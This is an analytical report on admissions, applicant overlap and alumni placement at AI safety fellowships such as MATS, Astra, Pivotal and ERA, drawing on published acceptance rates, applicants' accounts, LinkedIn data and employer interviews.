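MATS has the fullest admissions figures. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) is part of a website of admissions analyses with no named author. The page's remarks on applicants' education contradict its table, but its counts of completed applications are consistent with the acceptance rates MATS has given elsewhere. In the table below, places are the number of fellows for the seventh and eighth cohorts and the number of offers for the tenth.

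| Cohort | Completed applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth, summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Seventh, winter 2024–25 | 878 | About 80 | 80 ÷ 878 = 9.1% |
| Eighth, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 98 ÷ 1,454 = 6.7% |
| Ninth, winter 2026 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Tenth, summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 | 126 ÷ 2,210 = 5.7% |

MATS gets more applications for its summer cohorts than its winter ones, so it is fairer to compare the same seasons. Applications rose by 23% from summer 2024 to summer 2025 and by 48% from one winter to the next, even though Anthropic launched its fellowship and Constellation reopened Astra in this period. New programmes were therefore not shrinking MATS's applicant pool. They could still have been attracting its best applicants, because someone who applies to both MATS and Astra and chooses Astra still counts as a MATS applicant.

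The jump to 2,210 is probably due in part to a shorter application form. MATS told applicants in that round that most would finish it in an hour or two (MATS, 2026). In earlier rounds, a completed application seems to have included the streams' own questions, which could take much longer.

In the comments on his late-2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says that in summer 2025 MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who started an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, the lower rate implies that about 2,280 people started. The 2,210 people who completed the short form a year later may be more comparable with those 2,280 than with the 1,454 who completed the long form in 2025. On that comparison, interest in MATS hardly changed and its acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. MATS tells applicants in *How to get into MATS* that it selects about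 4–7%, a range that covers both ways of counting.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications. It had 31 fellows then, so it must have had about 94 applicants. The acceptance rate had fallen to about 9% by winter 2024–25, so most of the decline came before Anthropic had any fellows.

### The people MATS left on its waiting list

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, excluding duplicates. A language model screened out those who were clearly unsuitable, leaving 1,991. MATS used scores from a language model to cut these to 804, who then applied to particular streams. Mentors considered 519 of them more closely, for example by setting a test, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

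Those 63 people could have filled Pivotal's summer cohort of about 25 twice over. Mentors at MATS, a very selective programme, had thought them good enough to rank, so another programme could have found good fellows among them without competing with MATS for them. However, some mentors may have ranked a few people only as a precaution, and some of the 63 may already have had offers from Astra or Anthropic.

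An incoming MATS fellow argued in late 2025 that a 5% acceptance rate is fine if only 5% of applicants could do useful research, and wasteful if many more could. The waiting list suggests MATS turned away at least some capable people. It can't show how many of the other 2,000 or so applicants were capable, because most of their applications never reached a mentor.

### What acceptance rates cannot measure

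Pivotal (2026) puts its own acceptance rate at around 3%, and the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%. One of Anthropic's fellows reported being among 32 people chosen from more than 2,000 applications, a rate of less than 1.6%. An applicant to ERA heard that it made offers to about 1% of those who applied.

Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. When a reader suggested that the fellowships were getting more competitive every year, Pivotal replied that acceptance rates had probably stayed much the same for two years, because places had increased as fast as interest. Pivotal called this a rough guess, and added that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional while the standard for the last person admitted had barely changed. At a constant 3% acceptance rate, Pivotal's growth would mean that applications rose from about 500 a year to almost 1,300. The MATS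 acceptance rates fell a little over the same period, but by less than would be expected from its record number of applications.

Even exact acceptance rates would not show how many applicants the programmes share. Suppose that five programmes have 40 places each and nobody takes more than one place. If the same 1,000 people apply to all five, each programme accepts 4% of its applicants, but 200 of the 1,000 people, or 20%, get in somewhere. If 5,000 people apply to one programme each, with 1,000 applicants per programme, each programme still accepts 4%, but only 4% of the people get in.

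If people apply to an average of *k* programmes and each programme accepts a share *r* of its applications, the share of people who get a place is *k* × *r*. The programmes publish *r*, but the overlap between their applicant pools depends on *k*, which nobody knows.

The same double counting happens on a small scale within MATS, where people can apply to several tracks. In summer 2026 the five tracks had 1,683, 687, 445, 373 and 277 applicants. These figures add up to 3,465, but only 2,203 people applied. MATS can correct the total because it can tell which applications came from the same person. MATS, Astra and ERA would have to compare their applicant lists to correct their combined total.

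The number of people who refuse offers would be more informative than acceptance rates. If all five programmes in the example wanted the same 40 people, they would make 200 offers, and 160 would be refused. If the 5,000 applicants were all different people, nobody would have more than one offer. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, and its admissions website, which dates from May, lists 126 offers. If MATS filled its places from those offers, only about six people can have refused, so it would have lost very few people to rival programmes that summer. Pivotal and ERA could still have lost many more people to MATS than they took from it.

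### People who apply again and again

A large overlap in applicants would matter less if it were mostly people no programme wanted. One commenter on fellowship admissions repeated an old argument from software hiring, that good candidates apply to a few places and are soon hired, while weak ones apply everywhere for years. On this argument, an employer who takes one applicant in a hundred is not getting the best 1% of the profession.

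MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) provides some evidence against this. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, 569 people, had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among people who got as far as applying to empirical streams, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time ones. Returning applicants in this group were about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, compared with about 2.4 times in the full pool.

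People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, and some will have improved in the meantime, perhaps at another fellowship. So the figures don't prove that reapplying in itself improves an applicant's chances, but they suggest that the people who keep applying include many of the stronger candidates. If the same is true of people who apply to several programmes in one season, the programmes want some of the same applicants.

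### Three applicants' records

An applicant who writes as yeedrag published a log of the hours they spent applying for fellowships in 2025. It covers four of the in-person programmes:

| Programme | Hours | What took the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | General form 4, stream applications 13, coding test 2, work test 3 | Rejected |
| Astra | 17.5 | Form 3, coding test 2, work tests 7, research exercise 5, interview 0.5 | Accepted |
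| ERA | 3.5 | Form 2, recorded interview 0.5, live interview 1 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Form 2, coding and machine learning test 2 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The coding test is listed twice because Astra accepted the score from MATS, so counting it once gives a total of 45 hours. Applications to three other programmes took another 16 hours. The most demanding task was Astra's research exercise, which gave applicants five hours to form hypotheses about a topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation.

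At least three programmes wanted yeedrag or were close to wanting them, and so competed for the same applicant. ERA had picked yeedrag from a very large pool but lost them, and LASR Labs spent time assessing yeedrag, who then dropped out because of Astra. Pay doesn't seem to have decided the matter, since yeedrag chose Astra to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley. MATS rejected yeedrag despite a perfect score in the coding test, so the worst case in the worked example, where all the programmes want the same 40 people, evidently doesn't hold.

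*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) describes an even longer application for the summer 2024 cohort, which took 31 hours in total, including written answers for 13 mentors and nine interviews in a single week. Twelve mentors offered interviews and five wanted to take the applicant, who thought this was unusual. The applicant then turned MATS down for another opportunity, so those five mentors had spent time on someone who never came, though MATS could offer the place to the next person on the rankings.

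*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is the third account, written by a software-minded newcomer in South Africa who applied to every open fellowship, including Astra, ERA, MATS and Pivotal. Several rejected the applicant before MATS made an offer in November, leaving six weeks to resign from a job, give up a flat and leave the country. The author is sure that "fellowships compete for fellows" and warns programmes against setting the same deadlines, because a week may be enough for one second-round application but not for several, and strong candidates will probably skip the less prestigious programme.

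All three applicants applied to several programmes, but people who do that are the most likely to write about it. Someone who applied only to ERA, because Cambridge was close to home, would have had little to write about. The accounts show that the programmes share some good applicants, but not whether those applicants are a tenth of the pool or most of it.

### Whether it is worth applying

Pivotal found that its low acceptance rate was discouraging people, so it published a calculator to help them decide whether to apply. The calculator subtracts the income a person would give up from the value of the fellowship, then multiplies the result by the chance of getting in. It adds £10 for what the person learns by applying and subtracts the value of the time spent applying.

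In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance. The fellowship provides £7,500, the student values the other benefits at £8,000, and accepting would mean losing £3,000 from part-time work. The application takes four hours, which the student values at £20 each:

0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180

The student should apply, and would still come out ahead with a chance as low as 0.6%. Pivotal's other example is a professional with a much better chance, 10%, who values the other benefits at £10,000 but would give up £16,000 in salary. This application takes three hours, at £60 each:

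0.10 × (7,500 + 10,000 − 16,000) + 10 − 180 = −£20

If the professional could finish the application in two hours, the result would be £40 instead. For this reason, Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026.

Given these numbers, it makes sense for a student to apply to every similar programme, and for someone with a good job to be choosy. Applicant pools are therefore likely to overlap most among students and recent graduates. A programme that wants experienced people may have to compete mainly with their current employers.

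One reader who had felt discouraged thought the calculator was too optimistic. People looking for a new position may already be submitting as many applications as they can, so an application to Pivotal replaces one somewhere else. The reader also suspected that a few exceptional candidates have very good chances and most others have almost none, which would make the average misleading for everybody. Pivotal answered that people could account for much of this by setting a higher value on their time. It had already conceded that an application is worth less to someone likely to get a better offer elsewhere.

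The calculator also leaves out the total time applicants put in. Pivotal assumed a 3.5% acceptance rate and two to four hours per application, which works out to about 29 applications and 57 to 114 hours of applicants' time for each place. Some of that time goes into ideas they can use again, but much of it is lost.

In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, the author describes spending about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. They came to think they were getting better at appearing competent without becoming more competent, and started offering unpaid help to existing projects instead. They recommend this only to people with enough money to support themselves. Several readers pointed out that this excludes many people, such as those with children or student loans. Paid fellowships are worth most to these people because they can't afford to work unpaid.

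### Places that stay empty

A former Astra fellow who reviewed the evidence on AI safety hiring in spring 2026 found that many research fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a ratio of 29 applicants for every place doesn't mean that every place is filled. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance and policy programmes also took fewer people than they could, even though most of them had plenty of applicants. The reviewer relied on their own research, which was still unpublished, and didn't say which fellowships had empty places or how many.

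The most likely explanation is that programmes set a minimum standard and would rather leave a place empty than go below it. If so, the number of good applicants limits how many places they fill, and they compete for those applicants, because a person who chooses Astra over ERA may leave ERA with an empty place. The same could happen when someone withdraws late, because the next person on the list may already have accepted another offer or decided to keep their job.

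Pivotal's recruitment suggests the same. In its call for summer 2026, it offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a person it later accepted. A programme that rejects 97% of its applicants would not pay for referrals unless it thought some of the best people weren't applying. However, it may have wanted to reach people who had never considered a fellowship, which would enlarge the pool without taking anyone from MATS or ERA.

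The mentor-first design can also leave a programme short of suitable applicants in some subjects. It may have more good applicants in interpretability than it can take, but nobody suitable for a mentor in law. A rival programme makes this shortage worse only if it covers the same subjects.

### Better fellows or better applicants

Kidd disagreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, about what the falling acceptance rate at MATS meant. Kidd had written in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Habryka thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse, and said that by the end of the programme half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

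Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows. He cited the fall in the acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3%, and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. Habryka replied that his own theory predicted a falling rate. He had in mind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. As MATS became a known route to well-paid jobs in machine learning, it would attract more people who wanted those jobs and learned to look like good applicants. A rising acceptance rate would have counted against this theory.

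Habryka was right about the acceptance rate. If another 1,000 applicants with no chance of admission had completed the form in summer 2025, the rate would have dropped from 6.7% to 4.0%, and MATS could have chosen the same 98 fellows. A lower rate can result from more talented applicants, more gaming, or just a shorter application form.

Kidd also compared MATS with SPAR, a part-time online programme that had recently accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS. He was willing to bet that SPAR participants' research had less impact on average than that of MATS participants. Habryka readily agreed, since his complaint was about what MATS selected for, and he had never claimed that its selection was worse than picking people at random.

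Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but Habryka had an explanation for those too. If MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted mainly machine learning skill, and then found them fellows who had it, ratings would rise even if fellows understood less about the dangers of AI. Kidd agreed that this was basically what had happened. Habryka wondered whether MATS had each mentor's ratings over time, which would be a much fairer test.

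Mentors' ratings of fellows may not have risen recently. The overview in MATS (2026), an unsigned admissions website, gives averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Mentors may have expected more of each new cohort, so level ratings don't prove that fellows stopped improving. But they are little evidence of a steady rise or decline.

A person who had been a MATS fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that the quality of fellows had fallen slightly. They said the earlier cohort had more people who greatly impressed them, but also more who were very weak. They had met some 2025 fellows who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suspected that the early cohorts had done more for the field overall, because a few outstanding people matter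 more than the average. Kidd thought the share of fellows with a gift for new theoretical ideas had probably fallen, while their number had grown along with the programme.

Another explanation in the same discussion is that the first cohorts could draw on people who had followed AI safety for years and were waiting for an opportunity like MATS. As the cohorts grew, most of these people had already applied, and MATS had to recruit outside this group. Competition from other fellowships would have used up the group faster. Astra also wants people who already understand the field well for its strategy and governance stream, and yeedrag found that ERA's final interview required a solid grasp of AI safety and existential risk. LASR Labs, by contrast, tested yeedrag on standard machine learning, a skill that many more people have. The programmes are therefore more likely to run short of people with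 long experience of the field's arguments than of people who can train a model.

### Referrals, rejection letters and shared applications

Programmes and applicants waste effort if each programme assesses rejected applicants from scratch. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for the strongest people they reject. A letter would describe the person's strengths and weaknesses, explain why they didn't get a place, and include their answers so that the next programme could move them forward quickly. Letters would take longer to write than the usual compliments, and the paper recommends writing one only when the fellowship means it. The idea works only if other programmes trust the letters, so MATS, Astra and Anthropic would probably have to write them first.

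In a review of hiring, the former Astra fellow similarly suggested that a programme could invite candidates whom another had narrowly rejected straight to its second round, or that programmes could share a database of them. Some programmes already occasionally recommended rejected candidates to others. Pivotal's advice to apply to ERA was a public version of this, though it applied to anyone without a mentor in mind and did not indicate how strong they were.

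Another applicant collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that nearly all told people to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot's introductory AI safety courses, which are little help to someone who has finished them and narrowly missed a place at MATS. The applicant wanted different letters for people who nearly got in, people who need more experience, people who chose the wrong subject and people with little chance.

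Some programmes already gave rejected applicants some feedback. MATS sent different letters depending on the stage applicants had reached, and one person who reached the third stage received long feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. Constellation's letter explained what successful applicants had done well, and the person mainly responsible for it replied to the applicant's post to ask for suggestions. Another reader warned that detailed feedback takes time and can create legal risks in some countries, which may be why a few organisations still send only two or three sentences.

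One reader of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* wanted first application forms to take less than 15 minutes and not ask for a CV, because people spend hours tailoring it. The reader also wanted organisations to publish how many people had applied in the past and to stop encouraging everyone to apply when someone without experience has almost no chance. Pivotal's main form and the MATS general form have become shorter, but both still take most people much longer than 15 minutes.

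Astra and MATS have gone furthest towards a shared application. When yeedrag applied to both, Astra reused the references and coding score from MATS, which saved two hours and meant the referees didn't have to be asked twice. The two programmes are unlikely to have arranged this unless they expected many people to apply to both, so it is some of the best evidence that their applicants overlap. Sharing materials also makes it easier to apply to both, which should increase the overlap and lower both acceptance rates without making it harder to get into at least one of them.

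Astra and MATS reached different decisions about yeedrag even though they shared the evidence. If programmes shared a verdict, one mistake could make a person lose several chances, which is also a risk of Constellation's role in several programmes' admissions. A database that listed only near misses would avoid most of this harm.

A shared database of applicants was in development by September 2026 but not yet public. Its builders will need applicants' consent and must comply with data protection law. If the database links each person's applications across programmes, the fellowships could then count how many people apply to more than one.

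## Alumni career records

Until the programmes can compare their applicant lists, the best evidence of people doing more than one fellowship comes from LinkedIn. In a summer research project, probably in 2025, one analyst reviewed 647 profiles of past and current fellows from nine programmes: MATS, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI, IAPS, PIBBSS, Apart Labs, Talos Network and Tarbell. The nine do not include Astra, LASR Labs or the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, so a move to or from one of those could appear only if a fellow from one of the nine listed it.

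Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, including 13 who had done both. The other 508 listed no second fellowship.

### Who is in the dataset

The analyst picked programmes that seemed likely to lead straight to a job, and admitted the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Talos and Tarbell focus on placing people in jobs, while most of the others focus on research.

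The dataset includes only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, whom the analyst estimated to be a third to a half of all alumni. The programmes' own totals are roughly consistent with this estimate. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, which has had 446 fellows; 84 from ERA, which counts more than 200; and 67 from Pivotal, which reported 129 alumni in spring 2026. One reader suspected that many of the missing MATS alumni had left AI safety and no longer had much reason to mention the programme. The reader thought it less likely that they were senior enough to have removed it to avoid unwanted messages.

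"Another fellowship" included the part-time programs SPAR and AI Safety Camp, as well as the machine learning course ARENA. People are less likely to list these on a profile than a competitive full-time fellowship, so the true number who had done another fellowship beforehand is probably higher than 80.

The analyst's tables also seem to list most people under only one programme. Nine people moved directly between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done another fellowship. The nine rows add up to 665 people, only 18 more than the total number of individuals, although the analyst counted at least 43 moves between programmes. Someone who went from ERA to GovAI may therefore appear in only one of those two rows, so the percentages for individual programmes are rough.

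### ERA before, MATS after

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, and the reverse was true at MATS. Pivotal's figures are too close to suggest either pattern. ERA's numbers are also small, with 17 fellows doing another fellowship after and 8 before. If those 25 had been equally likely to do it before or after, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. The corresponding figure for MATS is under 2%, so the MATS pattern is less likely to be chance.

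The strongest links were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. MATS also had nine links with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA, and GovAI had nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. Only six people moved directly between MATS and ERA, counting both directions, and no more than four moved between Pivotal and either of them. Governance fellows therefore seem to move between similar programmes, while many people on the technical side do a course or a part-time project before MATS.

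Some applicants see the programmes as steps in much the same way. One applicant to several of them thought MATS and GovAI expected more seniority, or more knowledge of the field, than Pivotal, ERA and Talos did. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes in a grid by how ready an applicant should be. In its technical column, MATS, Astra and the two company fellowships are one stage above LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal. The author filled in the grid with help from Claude and said the placements were partly guesswork. One commenter strongly objected to placing ERA in the same box as SPAR.

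There are other explanations for ERA's figures. Its predecessor took mostly undergraduates in 2022, and students have more time ahead of them for a second fellowship. ERA also extends only its strongest fellows, while most MATS fellows get an extension. An ERA fellow who needs another six months may have to join GovAI or MATS, and will then have two fellowships on LinkedIn, while a MATS fellow who stays for nine months in total will have one.

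Attending many programmes does little by itself to get someone into MATS. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of earlier involvement in AI safety, such as courses and research programmes, barely distinguished the applicants whom mentors ranked from the rest. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have the higher count 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. But the count is crude, and ten weeks at ERA could look the same as a weekend project. A fellowship may help more through the reference it leads to, since MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted a mentor's ranking better than any other kind of reference.

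### Why career profiles say little about rivalry

Suppose someone applies to MATS and ERA in the same autumn. MATS rejects them, so they attend ERA in Cambridge, and MATS accepts them a year later. Their profile lists ERA and then MATS, which makes ERA look like a step towards MATS. Because the profile leaves out the rejection, it would look the same if they had not applied to MATS the first time.

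Career records show even less about refused offers. For example, yeedrag turned down ERA for Astra, but a LinkedIn profile would list only Astra. Failed applications are also missing. Two programmes could compete for the same people every season and still share almost no alumni, because a person can take only one place at a time.

Almost four in five people listed only one fellowship on their profiles. Even if many of them left out a course or a part-time project, the nine programmes seem to have taken mostly different people, rather than the same few moving between them.

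### Whether a second fellowship is wasteful

The analyst thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship, since these programmes were supposed to lead to jobs. Readers mostly disagreed. One compared it to an undergraduate doing internships in several fields, and said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. Another described a fellowship as mentoring and funding for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. A third wondered how many people came back mainly for the money and would have been better off with a grant.

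A second fellowship takes a place and a mentor's time that could have gone to a newcomer. But a MATS fellow who stays on for another year probably takes more mentor time than an ERA alumnus who does ten more weeks somewhere else, and nobody counts the extension as a second fellowship. The 11% is therefore weak evidence of waste. Second and third fellowships would be more worrying if people did them because they couldn't get jobs, but the profiles don't give their reasons.

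### The programmes' placement figures

Most of the programmes also publish figures on what happens to their alumni, and these look similar until one compares the definitions.

| Programme | Figure | Who is included | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort | Working full-time in AI safety |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Previous cohorts | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |
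| MATS | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| Anthropic | 25–50% | Previous cohorts | Receiving a full-time offer from Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joining Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

Constellation has the clearest definition because it counts only full-time work. But if the first Astra cohort had about 20 fellows, as planned, each person would change the result by about five percentage points, and "over 80%" would mean around 17 people.

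LASR Labs gives the highest figure, 90%, without explaining how it calculated it. The figure could include someone who "went on to" work in AI safety for six months and then left. LASR Labs also says that many alumni kept working with their supervisors or do safety research in a PhD, but it's unclear whether the 90% includes them.

MATS has described its 80% figure in different ways. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS limited the figure to people who had graduated before 2025, and said that 10% of the same group had co-founded active start-ups in the field. For summer 2026, MATS wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, without limiting the figure by graduation date. Its announcement to an academic mailing list for the same round included the limit. The difference matters because MATS has grown so fast that people who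 graduated in 2025 are a large share of its alumni, and they have had the least time to find a job.

Anthropic's percentages cover only its own offers and hires, while Astra and MATS also count a fellow who goes to Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute as a success. In an advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. A later version, for the July cohort, gave a range of 25–50%. By autumn, Anthropic reported instead that over 35% had joined. All three figures could be true, because the first two include people who declined offers and the range may reflect differences between cohorts. Together they suggest that perhaps one fellow in three joins the company.

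Pivotal and ERA publish lists of alumni and their employers but no placement rate. Pivotal's list includes Anthropic's fellowship, so Pivotal counts a place on another programme as a good outcome. Most people would probably agree, although a fellowship is not yet a job. OpenAI's fellowship has no alumni yet because its first cohort is still in progress.

The LinkedIn analyst also made a quick estimate that about 80% of people across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The analyst used AI tools to help extract the data and judged which jobs counted without a formal definition. The analyst called the estimate a rough indication, and one reader was surprised it was so high.

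### Which jobs count as safety work

Another reader asked how many alumni had joined the companies building the most capable models, and how many of those were working to make the models more capable. The analyst estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at these companies but not on teams with an explicit safety role.

MATS alumni themselves had trouble distinguishing safety work from capabilities work. A 2024 MATS survey gave them the option to say they worked on AI capabilities, and three eventually chose it. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third was helping start-ups intended to improve AI safety. A programme that counted everyone at Anthropic as working on safety would include the first two, while one that relied on alumni's own answers would exclude all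 three.

Placement rates depend even more on whether independent research counts. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing research on their own, sometimes on short grants. One of the respondents, who arguably shouldn't count as placed, had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living from grant to grant too stressful to continue.

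The date of a survey also matters. At the end of 2024, five months after its spring extension, MATS reported that 61% of fellows from that group were working full-time on AI safety. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in PhDs and 17% had not found work. The percentages fit a sample of 18 people, in which 6% is one person. MATS later gave a figure of 80% for fellows who graduated before 2025, which includes this group. Many may have found jobs in the meantime, or different people may have replied.

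### Who answers an alumni survey

The 2024 MATS alumni survey received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%, which implies that it covered about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents (78%) said they worked on alignment. The share among all 157 could range from 36% (56 ÷ 157), if none of the other 85 worked on alignment, to 90% (141 ÷ 157), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to answer a career survey, so the true share was probably below 78%.

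A later survey has the same weakness. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and MATS acknowledges in an online analysis that they were mostly the engaged and successful ones, so the results should be treated as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent, since its table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, while the text below gives 50% to 80% or more. The table lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at a leading AI company and 94% of them as also working at an AI safety organisation. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding contains a mistake, and in both cases the table can't be used as a placement rate.

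Alumni's answers about what had helped them are more believable. Thirty-two named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. So some of the benefit comes from alumni being able to show employers that MATS chose them and a mentor liked their work.

### The same employers on several lists

The programmes name some of the places where their alumni have worked. Each chose its own examples, so a gap in this table doesn't mean that none of a programme's alumni worked there.

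| Employer | Astra | LASR Labs | MATS | Pivotal | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Apollo Research | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | – | Yes | Fellowship | – |
| Redwood Research | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| METR | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| RAND | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
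| Coefficient Giving | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| GovAI | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| IAPS | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The UK AI Security Institute is the only employer on all five lists. Astra and MATS have the most similar lists, with six employers in common. The two governance groups are on both the ERA and Pivotal lists. Because the lists overlap, alumni of different programmes probably often apply for the same jobs.

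The lists also go out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people and places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, but higher up the same page says she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA also still lists Edward Kembery at GovAI, while Constellation lists him as an Astra mentor from the Safe AI Forum. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving, another ERA alumna, also mentors for Astra. A placement percentage would not show that at least two ERA alumni now mentor for another programme.

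### The missing comparison

These figures don't show how many alumni would have found the same jobs anyway. The programmes choose people who already look promising, and some would have done well without a fellowship. Kidd wrote that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those without it. A programme could raise its placement rate just by admitting more people with research experience.

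In the 2024 survey, only 8% of alumni who had got past the first round for a job said MATS had contributed nothing to it. But people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. Kidd thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a city like Berkeley and hope to find a mentor. They might also have published a paper and met an employer.

A better comparison for MATS would be between the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on its waiting list. The two groups should be fairly similar because selection is imprecise. In three earlier cohorts, the information MATS had from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list worked in AI safety two years later, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14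 points, assuming everyone replied. One cohort would be enough to detect a 20-point effect but not a 10-point one.

Some of the 63 will have since gone to Astra, Pivotal or another fellowship. If they did as well as the MATS fellows, and those who found no fellowship did worse, that would suggest that the programmes are largely interchangeable and that each extra place was useful. Kidd suggested in the comment thread *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that it might be worth following the alumni of several programmes, including ERA and PIBBSS, over time, but following the applicants those programmes rejected would reveal more.

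## Interviews with employers and the argument over adding programmes

Employers can describe the jobs they could not fill, which alumni profiles leave out. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS to learn how it should prepare its fellows for work. MATS chose the organisations, which were AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical research, so the findings on governance are based on fewer interviews.

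### A shortage of supervisors

Teichman found that the field has many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation with money for new staff may still be unable to take them on. It then hires people who can choose their own questions and work alone from the start. Because a bad hire would use up supervision it can't spare, it gives the most weight to a reference from someone it trusts who has worked with the applicant, and less to publications and interviews. Employers value fellowships because a mentor who has watched a fellow work for three months can give such a reference.

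Some large organisations were exceptions, with people free to supervise but no permission to add staff. At the leading AI companies, jobs applying safety research to products usually go to engineers who already work there. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions, and engineers can learn to make that trade-off only inside the companies.

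The people who could supervise new employees often also mentor fellows, so another fellowship could slow down hiring while adding to the number of people looking for jobs. But a mentor who later hires a fellow has already done part of the training, and some fellows, like Aryan Bhatt, become supervisors themselves. The net effect on hiring depends on how many fellows become supervisors, and employers cannot tell how many will.

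The interviewees also disagreed about how long a fellowship should be. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce much less research. Astra and Pivotal have moved towards longer programmes. More employers might trust a fellowship's assessments of its fellows if mentors filled in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, as some interviewees suggested.

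MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing line of research, Connectors come up with new lines, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the experiments. If they are right, fellowships in which a mentor supplies the project may be training people for work that AI will soon do. ERA's fellows have to find their own question, so they get more practice at the work Connectors do.

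A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's earlier May 2024 study had come true. The reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed useful and the emphasis was shifting. Employers' forecasts therefore deserve less weight than their accounts of how they hire now.

### Other employers and other shortages

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the hardest people to find are those who can lead work independently and care deeply about the risks of AI. This supports half of Teichman's finding, but BlueDot does not say that junior researchers are plentiful. It describes a typical good candidate as someone who could have gained the necessary experience at a technology company or in government,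 and recommends its own free course for such people to learn about the field.

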